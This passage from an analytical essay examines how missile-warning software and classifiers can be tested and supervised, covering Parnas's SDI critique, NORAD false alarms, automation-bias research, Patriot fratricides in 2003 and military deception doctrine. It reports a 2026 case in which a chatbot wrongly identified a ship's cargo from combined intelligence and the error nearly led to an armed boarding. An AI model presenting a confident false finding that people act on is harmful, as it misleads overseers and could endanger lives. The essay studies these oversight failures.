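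They also rejected a single numerical limit for all software. A nuclear reactor's protection system might need only a few lines of code, whereas air traffic control needs an enormous network of programs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore, who works at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, adds that engineers who merely follow a standard can miss opportunities to reduce risk.

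Engineers might be able to measure how reliably a coded plausibility check follows its instructions if the check is short and its designers have stated exactly what it should do. They would still need other evidence that a check following those instructions would detect an attack.

### Parnas's objection to missile-defence software

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft, raised this problem in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). The eight essays explain why he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's programme to develop a defence against ballistic missiles.

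Parnas began with a difference between software and most older kinds of engineering. A beam that holds 10 tonnes and 30 tonnes will normally hold 20, because small changes in load cause small changes in strain. Testers cannot assume that a program will handle the cases between those they have tried, because a small change in input can cause a large change in output. For example, a program might correctly count 10 missiles and 200 missiles but show none when there are 256, because its counter has only eight binary digits and has gone back to zero.

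His argument about SDI had several further steps:

1. The software would need assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys in order to recognise them and filter out noise. The enemy could change some of their characteristics on the day of the battle.
2. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before it had to work.
3. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Programmers had flown by helicopter to Navy ships to make such repairs, but a missile attack would be over too quickly for this.
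4. The system would combine many sensors, weapons and computers, and different groups would keep changing them. Each change could create new errors.

He concluded that nobody could have much confidence in the system, even if it happened to work.

John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, replied in a draft called *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. This is true, but it answers only part of the objection, because programmers might prove that the software meets its specification without knowing whether the specification describes the enemy's missiles correctly. Other advisers thought SDI could make the software manageable by designing it together with the rest of the system. That would make the software simpler, but it would not provide a realistic test.

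Official studies also raised doubts about testing. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned that SDI's software might fail the first and only time it was needed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*, a report on preparations for testing, identified gaps between what the system required and the technology likely to be available.

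A plausibility check is a far smaller program than the SDI software Parnas criticised, so his points about size are less serious here. The lack of a realistic test is just as serious, and so is the enemy's ability to change what the sensors will detect. But a warning filter has the advantage that it can pass a doubtful signal to officers, whereas SDI would have had to aim and fire weapons within minutes.

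### Substitutes for a real attack

Missile tests provide real rockets and sensor data. Hart and Goldwater explain that the American satellites compared each infrared signal with signals from earlier Soviet launches. Tests can therefore show that a sensor detects a particular missile and that the software recognises it. They can also be used to measure a miss rate, as with the American radio system of the 1960s. Even if that system had detected all 210 Soviet launches in its record, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on its miss rate at about 1.4%.

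Countries usually test missiles a few at a time, often from known sites. A test of four missiles cannot show whether the warning computers would keep up with hundreds, and it may not show whether they would recognise an attack from an unexpected direction. The country testing the missiles also decides which ones to test and could save an unusual flight path or decoy for a war.

Wartime launches are better evidence in one respect, because they are real attacks. American satellites detected Iraq's Scud missiles during the 1991 Gulf War. But Scuds were short-range, and their flights did not test the northern radars or the procedures for handling a nuclear attack on the United States.

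Without real attacks to test a filter on, engineers can simulate them. They can create an attack with hundreds of missiles, remove a radar halfway through, and run the same case thousands of times with small changes. Such tests are good for finding programming errors and overloads. Their main weakness is that the simulator's developers have to decide what an attack looks like. If they and the filter's designers share a mistaken belief about enemy tactics, the filter will pass every test because the tests contain the same mistake. Even three million simulated attacks would not be independent trials if they were all built on that belief.

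Red teams, which play the enemy and try to defeat a system, can look for cases its designers left out. They are more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating a failure rate. The rule of three does not apply to their attempts, because the teams choose them deliberately instead of drawing them at random from possible attacks. If a skilled team fails to deceive a filter, that is encouraging, but a real enemy may have more time, better intelligence or a different idea.

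Formal proof uses mathematics to show that a program or design has a stated property. Littlewood and Strigini mention proving that a system produces a certain output only when two modules agree. Engineers could prove in the same way that a filter never confirms an attack without both satellite and radar data. The proof would cover every possible input, including untested ones, but it would not show that the satellite and radar are independent or that both would detect a real attack.

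Proofs can also contain mistakes. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a supposedly proven property turned out to be false. Without them, it is hard to decide how much confidence a proof should add to test results.

A classifier, which assigns objects to categories such as "missile" or "aircraft", can be harder to check if engineers train it on examples instead of writing the complete rule themselves. Training adjusts the program until it sorts the examples correctly. For a nuclear attack, the examples would have to come from missile tests and simulations. If engineers tested the classifier on more cases from the same simulator, a high score could mean only that it had learned the simulator's mistakes. Retraining might also change its answers to old cases, so engineers would have to repeat the earlier tests.

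### When the test becomes a false alarm

Testing a warning system can produce a false warning. In March 1980, four months after simulation data caused the November alarm, NORAD had two more incidents with test data in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) includes two accounts of them.

The first incident, on 5 March, involved PAVE PAWS West, a new radar that was built to detect submarine-launched missiles and had not yet entered service. After two successful simulations, the staff started another simulation tape at 19:44 Greenwich time, and the radar's computer treated one simulated target as real. The information went to NORAD, which convened a missile display conference a minute later. A NORAD general was monitoring the test, and NORAD immediately recognised the mistake.

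The next day, NORAD tested the links between a warning satellite and the command posts. As extra precautions, the staff had notified everyone 72 hours in advance, switched on lights to show that a test was under way and connected the participants by telephone. But someone set a switch at the satellite's ground station in Australia to the wrong position, and the test data went out as real. The Joint Chiefs' memorandum says the operator in Australia set it wrongly, but William Perry, the Defense Department's head of research and engineering, wrote that staff in the United States had given the wrong order.

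No military forces reacted to either incident. The precautions worked on 6 March because everyone involved already knew about the test and soon realised what had happened. Because of their advance knowledge, the incident provides little evidence about how officers would have treated the same data without notice. An unannounced test would measure their judgment better, but it would be more likely to start a military response. During an announced test, officers might dismiss a real attack as part of the exercise.

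NORAD's separate test facility, which opened later that year, removed much of this danger. GAO reported that engineers could use it to test the software under heavy loads without touching the live system. But a separate copy may not contain every fault in the original. NORAD had to run its live equipment to reproduce the June 1980 error, which caused the second alarm. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) summarises GAO testimony that NORAD had addressed the known problems but that false events had not stopped.

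### Do officers pass the same test?

Like the software, the officers who assess missile warnings have never faced a real nuclear attack. Their peacetime record gives some confidence that they will reject false alarms, but no bound on how often they would reject warnings of a real attack. Someone who distrusts the software because it has never faced an attack should have the same doubt about the officers.

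The alarm of November 1979 came closest to an unannounced test because the data showed a realistic attack. NORAD's staff began the procedures for a mass raid, which suggests they would not have ignored a convincing warning. But even if this counts as a success, one success in one trial shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 95%.

People are harder to test than software. A team of officers cannot assess three million simulated attacks, and its members would learn from each one. They may also behave differently when they know nobody is in danger. New officers replace them after a few years, so the record of one team is only indirect evidence about the next. Engineers can copy a program exactly and give every copy the same difficult case.

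Officers have experience that a program may lack. They have dealt with broken equipment, confused colleagues and incomplete information in other jobs, and some of that experience probably carries over to an attack. But Littlewood and Strigini's caution about new software also applies to officers. Past success is good evidence only if the new task is similar, and nobody knows how similar an ordinary emergency is to the first minutes of a nuclear war.

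Airports partly solve a related problem by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real luggage, so that screeners see more threats and supervisors can measure how many they miss. This should also reduce the tendency, found in the visual-search experiments, to overlook rare targets. The equivalent in missile warning would be to show officers simulated attacks without telling them. This would produce better evidence about missed attacks than decades of shifts without an attack, but doing it on a live system would deliberately recreate the conditions of the November 1979 false alarm.

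A command could do this more safely in a centre with no connection to the forces, as long as the officers did not know which shifts were exercises. It could give the software the same cases and compare the errors. Littlewood and Strigini note that the risk of a new alarm system is easy to assess only if the system behaves almost exactly like the old one. The cases on which the officers and the software disagreed would therefore deserve the closest study. For attacks that nobody has seen, however, the people who wrote the exercise would still decide the correct answer.

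## Do people supervising a classifier still judge for themselves?

Comparing officers' answers with the software's is informative only if the officers form their own opinions. On duty, they usually see the software's answer before they examine anything else. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it against other evidence. It can lead to a commission error, in which someone acts on a wrong output, for instance by firing at a friendly aircraft that a classifier labelled a missile. It can also lead to an omission error, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alarm, as when a radar operator overlooks a real missile.

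### The experiment of 1999

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both errors. They had 80 students watch gauges and respond to certain events in a basic flight simulator. Half the students also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

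In a few events, the computer failed to alert the students when it should have. Students who relied on it responded correctly to 59% of these events, while those who had only the gauges responded correctly to 97% of them. In a few other events, the computer gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauge readings contradicted it.

The students with the computer did well when it was right, which was most of the time, so the experiment does not show that people are better off without such aids. But with a computer watching the gauges for them, many students stopped using the gauges themselves. In missile warning, the rare cases in which the software fails may matter most.

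Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about cockpit design. Students on a simple simulator are weak evidence of how professionals behave, but Mosier, Skitka and Heers found both kinds of error among airline pilots in simulated flights. The pilots were also likely to remember seeing confirming signs that had never appeared, much as a supervisor on the Vincennes remembered the wrong altitude. Operators may therefore believe, and tell an inquiry, that they checked the machine's answer when they had not.

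Omission errors can have causes other than laziness or blind trust, and Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can hide these differences. For example, an officer may relax because the alarm's silence is evidence that there is no attack. If the alarm detects 95% of attacks and rarely sounds without one, its silence divides the odds of an attack by about 20. It is reasonable for the officer to relax somewhat, but a mistake to stop looking at the sensors, which could reveal the 5% of attacks that the alarm misses.

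### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computers track and classify objects, and can fire automatically if the crew selects that mode. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Patriot computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signals. The computer's criteria were broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's identification signal, probably because its transponder had lost power.

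The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could not see the wider air traffic around them. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but did not focus on recognising false alarms. The crew believed the classification and fired in self-defence.

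According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. Waiting would have been a useful test of the classification, but dangerous if the missile had been real. A crew that knew how unlikely an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was could have accepted more of this risk.

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had identified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

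The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that Patriot had done well against the nine ballistic missiles it engaged. But coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so the radars might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At that volume, even with one misclassification per million observations, the system would mistake friendly aircraft for missiles several times.

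The board also found that the identification equipment performed poorly and that the units shared too little information. It described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people could not have kept up, but the attacks in 2003 were small. The board recommended giving operators more control through new displays, software and training.

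John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for decades. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he criticised the assumption that putting a person in charge of an automated system is enough to make it safe. People supervising a system that is nearly always right have little to do for long periods, then must understand a rare failure within seconds. He thought only expert crews could manage this, and that the Army's training relied too much on routine drills. In his view, a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a "de facto fully automated system".

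Hawley's argument fits the official findings, but automation bias is only part of the explanation. The students in the 1999 study could have checked reliable gauges. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no air picture by radio, no reply from the aircraft's transponder and a minute to decide. Even a sceptical crew would have had little evidence for overruling the computer, and more training alone would not have supplied it.

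### What a supervisor's approval is worth

Suppose that a classifier has labelled an object a missile, and that the label is right half the time. A supervisor approves 99% of the correct labels. The value of the supervisor's approval then depends on how many of the wrong labels also get through:

| Wrong labels the supervisor approves | Likelihood ratio of the approval | Probability of a missile after approval |
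|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.04 | 51% |
| 65% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 91% |
| 1% | 99 | 99% |

The second row uses the rate at which the students followed wrong instructions. At that rate, the supervisor's approval raises the probability of a missile only from 50% to 60%. Someone higher in the chain of command who hears that both the computer and an officer have identified a missile may treat them as two independent sources, although the officer's approval adds little to the computer's report.

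Two people who see the same output tend to make the same mistakes. When Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, the crews were just as likely to follow wrong instructions and to miss events the computer had not mentioned. If two supervisors made independent mistakes, adding the second would help, because both would approve only 65% × 65%, or about 42%, of the wrong labels.

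The number of cases also limits what supervisors can do. Joshua Keating writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, with the help of an AI system called Maven. Reviewing each target for just five minutes would take one person 83 hours. One of those strikes hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, probably because the system had outdated data. A supervisor who checked the target against the same data would have found no discrepancy.

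### Are people and software better together?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, self-confidence and the way the system was described also made a difference.

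This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make officers worse supervisors than no introduction. However, the researchers compared people who already had different backgrounds instead of randomly assigning some to learn about AI. The participants were also members of the public who were not facing a real missile attack.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required making a decision rather than creating something, such as text.

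Combining people with software tended to beat either alone when the people were more accurate than the software, but tended to do worse than the software alone when the software was more accurate. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the software is wrong. This is difficult to apply to missile warning because nobody knows whether officers or software would be better at recognising a real attack.

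More recent medical research has been mixed. In a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women, software helped radiologists read mammograms and decided which images needed a second reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (2025) that this method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. The rate of false positives was nearly the same, and the radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. In 2026, the same team reported that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings with the software, compared with 1.76 without it. This showed that using the software was no worse than the usual method, but not that it was better.

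The trial is strong evidence that a carefully designed combination can work outside a laboratory. It does not contradict Vaccaro and colleagues' main finding, because it did not test the software without radiologists.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) report a less encouraging result in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who got the original advice, although all 44 had taken a course on using AI and were free to ignore the chatbot. The experiment was small, but it extends the 1999 finding to trained professionals and to software that explains its advice in fluent prose.

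Supervision may also weaken the skills it depends on. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish clinics that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the software, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before it was introduced. This was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop. But officers who mostly confirm a classifier's answers could lose practice in the same way.

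### The Chinese ship, 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence warning circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

According to CNN's account, as summarised by Ynetnews in *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about information from the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government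 one.

It is also unclear how the intercepts got into the chatbot's answer. Ynetnews describes the system drawing them from government databases, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes the analyst supplying them. If the chatbot retrieved them itself, the analyst may never have read the originals.

Other people believed the report and acted on it. Four sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and that military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

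A human check stopped the operation, but only at a late stage. Keating points out that CNN does not explain how the officials found the error. They may have found it in a routine review, or someone may have become suspicious. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* adds that there is no information on what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often such a check would succeed.

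Evidence for the incident itself is also limited, because every account depends on CNN's anonymous sources. One source called the report "entirely false". Ynetnews attributes the remark that it "almost started a war" to the same person, but The Indian Express attributes it to a different one. Either way, the remark was an opinion about what would have followed a boarding. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Senators Warner, Reed and Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate, and notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish the failures. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that two members of the House later cited the incident when they requested a White House briefing on AI chatbots.

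Keating regards the incident as a textbook example of automation bias. This is probably true of the analyst, who passed on the chatbot's conclusion apparently without checking it against the manifest. It is less clearly true of the officials, who were trusting a colleague and seem to have learned only at the end that a chatbot was involved. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* describes the standard report as a type of document that military officials trust, and in this case the format hid the chatbot's role. A note saying that software had identified the cargo, with the original manifest attached, would have let the first reader check the identification.

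The combined sources may also have looked like corroboration. The manifest and the intercepts could have been independent evidence, but one chatbot interpreted both, so a single mistake could affect the whole conclusion. Similarly, in 1979 a single cause put the same false attack on three command posts' screens.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts had always failed to explain where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about the source. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. They also said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools and that analysts were under pressure to report faster. None of them gave an error rate, so it is impossible to tell whether AI has made false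 reports more common or only changed how they arise.

### Distrust after repeated false alarms

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave different groups alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most people responded about as often as the alarm was right. This works badly because someone who responds to a random quarter of the alarms will miss three-quarters of the real emergencies. They would do better to consider how much harm a miss would cause, and respond to every alarm if the harm would be severe.

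An organisation can also respond to false alarms by turning the system off. In August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill while approaching Guam, killing 228 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a ground-based system for warning controllers about low-flying aircraft could have detected the danger. The Federal Aviation Administration had disabled it over most of the area because it produced so many unnecessary warnings.

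False alarms do not always have this effect. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 collision warnings at American air traffic control centres, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more of them, but there was no sign that they ignored more of the real ones or responded more slowly. They had often begun to separate the aircraft before the warning sounded.

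The controllers constantly watched their own radar picture, so they did not have to rely on the alarm's record to decide whether to trust it. The American officers of 1980 were in a similar position when they compared the false missile counts with the satellite data. Access to the original evidence seems to protect against both kinds of mistake, as long as people have time to use it and keep looking.

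Without such access, reducing false alarms can deprive supervisors of practice in catching a classifier's mistakes. They get that practice when the classifier is wrong every week, although they may start to ignore it. If it is wrong only once in ten years, they get no practice. They also have a strong reason to trust it, which is what worried Podvig about the American warning system.

### Which remedies work?

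Training is the most commonly proposed remedy. In their study of crews, Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. People are prompted to check a recommendation when it appears on a screen, but nothing prompts them to check when the system is silent. Alberdi et al. also argue that training and new procedures do not address all the causes of apparent over-reliance.

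Experience partly protects people from following a classifier's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Choosing experienced officers would therefore help, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

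There is limited evidence that holding people responsible makes them check automation more carefully. Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would have to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever they had been told, did check the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only in a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Making an officer answerable for a classifier's mistakes may therefore not make him better at finding them.

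Another remedy is to have people judge the evidence before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other ways of making people stop and think. People accepted wrong advice less often with these methods than when they were simply shown an explanation of the advice. Participants liked the methods less, however, and those who already enjoyed demanding mental work benefited most.

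But Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found a drawback to having people record their own opinion before seeing the AI's. In *Who Goes First?*, an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who did this were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. If a classifier is usually right, this could increase the total number of errors.

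The remedy seems most suitable when there is time and the original evidence is available. A second analyst could have read the Chinese ship's manifest without seeing the chatbot's conclusion, and the boarding could have waited for the result. The Patriot crew of March 2003 had a minute to decide and almost no evidence to judge from. In missile warning, a display could alert an officer to a new detection and show the sensor data for a few seconds before revealing the software's classification. This would take little time, but it would help only with detections that the software reported. To catch the ones it rejected, officers would also need to examine a random sample of them, which they could do without the pressure of an alarm.

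## How do deceivers use what commanders already believe?

Even officers who examine the sensor data before seeing a classifier's answer have beliefs about how an enemy would attack. Those beliefs can help them reject a false alarm, as when Petrov doubted that a war would begin with five missiles. An enemy who knows those beliefs can exploit them to make officers believe a false alarm or dismiss a real attack.

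### Planning backwards from a decision

The US Department of the Army's field manual *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) defines military deception as deliberately misleading enemy decision-makers so that they act, or fail to act, in a way that helps the deceiver's side. Changing their beliefs is not enough; in one example, the aim is for the enemy to keep its armoured reserve out of the way for the first 36 hours of an attack.

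Planners start from that aim and work backwards:

1. **Do:** What should the enemy do or not do?
2. **Think:** What must the enemy commander believe in order to do it?
3. **See:** What must he see, or not see, in order to believe it?

The commander then goes through the same steps in the opposite order. He sees something, draws a conclusion and acts on it.

A deceiver's target is the person with the authority to decide. Sensors and intelligence staff are usually "conduits", which carry information to that person. The Department of the Army calls any point along the way that combines or biases information a "filter". By this definition, an officer who distrusts reports of small attacks and a program that requires a minimum number of missiles are both filters, and a deceiver would want to study both.

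Some deceptions increase ambiguity by offering several plausible explanations, so that a cautious commander waits too long. Others reduce ambiguity by supporting what the commander already thinks, which leaves him "especially certain and very wrong". Either type could make a warning officer miss an attack, through hesitation or through confidence that the alarm is false.

The Department of the Army considers deception suitable when the enemy has known preconceptions, has known flaws in its decision-making or is under pressure to act. Warning officers are under pressure whenever an alarm sounds. Published inquiries into past false alarms also reveal some of the officers' preconceptions and procedures, although these inquiries help engineers repair the warning system.

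### Magruder's principle

Magruder's principle is that it is generally easier to strengthen a belief than to change it. It is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general in the American Civil War who had to delay a larger Union army advancing on Richmond. The Union commander, George McClellan, already thought he faced more troops than he did, and Magruder encouraged the mistake. Overestimating the threat made McClellan cautious, which shows that a false alarm can also help a deceiver who wants the other side to do nothing.

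The Department of the Army took this principle and its other maxims from *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, a CIA study. The study attributes the principle to people's tendency to look for information that supports their opinions. Bayes' rule provides another explanation, which applies even to people without that bias.

Suppose a commander thinks there is an 80% chance that the enemy will land at A and a 20% chance that it will land at B, so the odds in favour of A are 4:1. To make him 90% sure of A, a deceiver has to raise those odds to 9:1, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25. To make him 90% sure of B, the deceiver has to raise the odds in favour of B from 1:4 to 9:1. This takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36, which is 16 times as large.

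The historical evidence is harder to assess. Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, collected more than a hundred cases of surprise and deception from wars between 1914 and 1968. Operations that used deception usually achieved surprise, and American doctrine writers have cited such data to support Magruder's principle.

Such a collection probably overstates how often deception works, because historians are more likely to hear about the successes. Suppose that half of all deceptions succeed, and that historians learn of 90% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. Out of 100 deceptions, they would know of 45 successes and 10 failures, an apparent success rate of 82%.

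If this bias affected every kind of deception equally, the data could still show correctly that reinforcing a belief works more often than changing one. But planners who choose to reinforce a belief often know what the enemy believes because they have good intelligence, and good intelligence would help with any deception. Researchers also have to decide what a commander believed before the battle when they already know how it ended. Whaley's cases therefore make the principle plausible but do not measure how large an advantage it gives. They also concern conventional wars, where commanders often had days to reconsider.

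### Jones's dilemma

Deception usually becomes harder when the target has more channels through which to learn the truth, because any one of them may contradict the false story. But the more channels a deceiver manipulates, the more likely the target is to believe that story. This is called Jones's dilemma, after R. V. Jones, a British scientist who worked on scientific intelligence.

A hypothetical warning system illustrates both effects. Suppose the prior probability of an attack is 10%. Each of the system's channels reports 90% of real attacks and reports an attack 10% of the time when there is none. The channels' ordinary errors are independent, but when there is no attack, a deceiver may control every channel and make them all report one.

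| Channels that all report an attack | Probability of attack, ignoring deception | With a 5% chance that a deceiver controls them all | If that chance halves with each added channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| 3 | 99% | 61% | 86% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 59% | 92% |

A commander who ignores the possibility of deception is almost certain of an attack after four reports. If a deceiver could control four channels as easily as one, the third and fourth reports should not increase the commander's confidence. They are useful only if each additional channel makes it less likely that the deceiver controls them all, as in the last column. Their value therefore depends on how hard the channels are to manipulate together, which a count of sensors does not measure.

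A deceiver may also silence a channel that would contradict the false story. But the Department of the Army warns planners to preserve some channels, because the story needs a way to reach its target. Officers who lose a sensor during an alarm therefore cannot trust the remaining ones more just because they still work.

*Second World War Deception*, a study of six operations, gives seven reasons for the Allies' success, including control of all the key channels, good intelligence about the enemy's reactions, central planning, secrecy and enough time. Because the list is drawn from effective operations, it does not show which of these were necessary, but control of the channels and intelligence about German reactions were both important in 1944.

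### Calais, 1944

Before the Allied invasion of France, Hitler and his senior military advisers thought the Allies would most likely land at the Pas de Calais. This was reasonable, since the Channel is narrowest there, which would have meant a short crossing and better air cover. A landing there would also have reversed Germany's own 1940 plan for invading England.

The Allies knew from reconnaissance and intercepted messages that the Germans expected a landing at Calais. They planned to land in Normandy, so they had to keep the Germans worried about Calais. The British had captured all the German agents they knew of in Britain and turned them into double agents, but held them back until the invasion, when deceiving the Germans would matter most. A German officer could take reports from several of these agents as corroboration, even though the British controlled them all.

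The German commanders believed a false alarm about Calais, which made them slower to respond to the real attack in Normandy. They kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the landings of 6 June, in case the main invasion was still to come.

It is hard to say how much of this delay the deception caused. The Germans already expected a landing at Calais and would probably have kept some forces there anyway. The evidence from Norway has the same weakness. The Allies learned from intercepts that German troops had remained there and concluded that their deception had worked, but the troops might have stayed without it. Any deception that follows Magruder's principle is difficult to evaluate because it leaves the target doing more or less what he had already planned.

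### Israel, 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The Department of the Army writes that Egypt had mobilised its reservists 23 times before it attacked. Over the previous year, a source had several times given Israel a date for the start of war, and each date had passed without an attack. In May, Israel had responded to signs of war with a costly mobilisation, but no attack came.

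Egypt chose what each mobilisation would lead to, so its 23 mobilisations without an attack were little guide to what it would do next. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a clean record shows why an observer might still have relaxed. It gives a probability of 23 ÷ (23 + 1), or about 96%, that the next mobilisation would also be harmless, but it treats the mobilisations as repeated trials with a constant risk.

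Even a 4% chance of war could have justified a response. If being caught unprepared is 50 times as bad as mobilising for nothing, the threshold for mobilising is about 2%. But a government that followed this rule would have had to mobilise for every such warning, repeatedly taking reservists away from their jobs. Repeated false alarms make the next warning seem less likely to be true and leaders less willing to respond again.

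The record can also mislead because a correct warning may prompt a mobilisation that persuades the enemy to call off the attack, and the warning will then look like a false alarm. If Israeli leaders judged their sources only by whether an attack followed, they might have lost confidence in a source that was right.

Israel began to mobilise its reserves on the morning of the attack, so the Department of the Army goes too far in claiming that nobody believed the source when he finally gave the right date. Repetition was also only one cause of the delay. Israeli military intelligence thought Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel. Egypt's harmless mobilisations supported this belief, so its deception also followed Magruder's principle.

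The Allies had wanted the Germans to expect an attack at Calais that was not coming, whereas Egypt wanted Israel to dismiss a real one. Egypt could not easily hide the movement of a whole army, so it had to make that movement look routine.

In February 1942, the Germans had used the same approach against British radar operators. Three large German warships at Brest, in western France, had to escape past the British coast. The Germans jammed the British radars at the same time every day until the operators took the interference for an atmospheric disturbance. The operators did not recognise the jamming as a warning on the day the ships left.

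### When scepticism becomes predictable

Commanders can dismiss a true warning even when no enemy is trying to deceive them. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft got lost and made a forced landing in Belgium. Its passengers tried and failed to burn the top-secret plans they were carrying, which described an attack on Belgium and the Netherlands. The Belgian authorities thought the documents were part of a deception because they could not believe the Germans would be so careless with real ones.

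The Department of the Army says that people distrust information that comes too easily and trust what they have worked to find. It adds that successful deceptions have often relied on the target to obtain or interpret the evidence himself. An officer who checks an alarm may therefore be too confident in a detail he found himself, if a deceiver expected him to look for it. Checking still helps, mainly when he uses a source that the deceiver could not easily have prepared.

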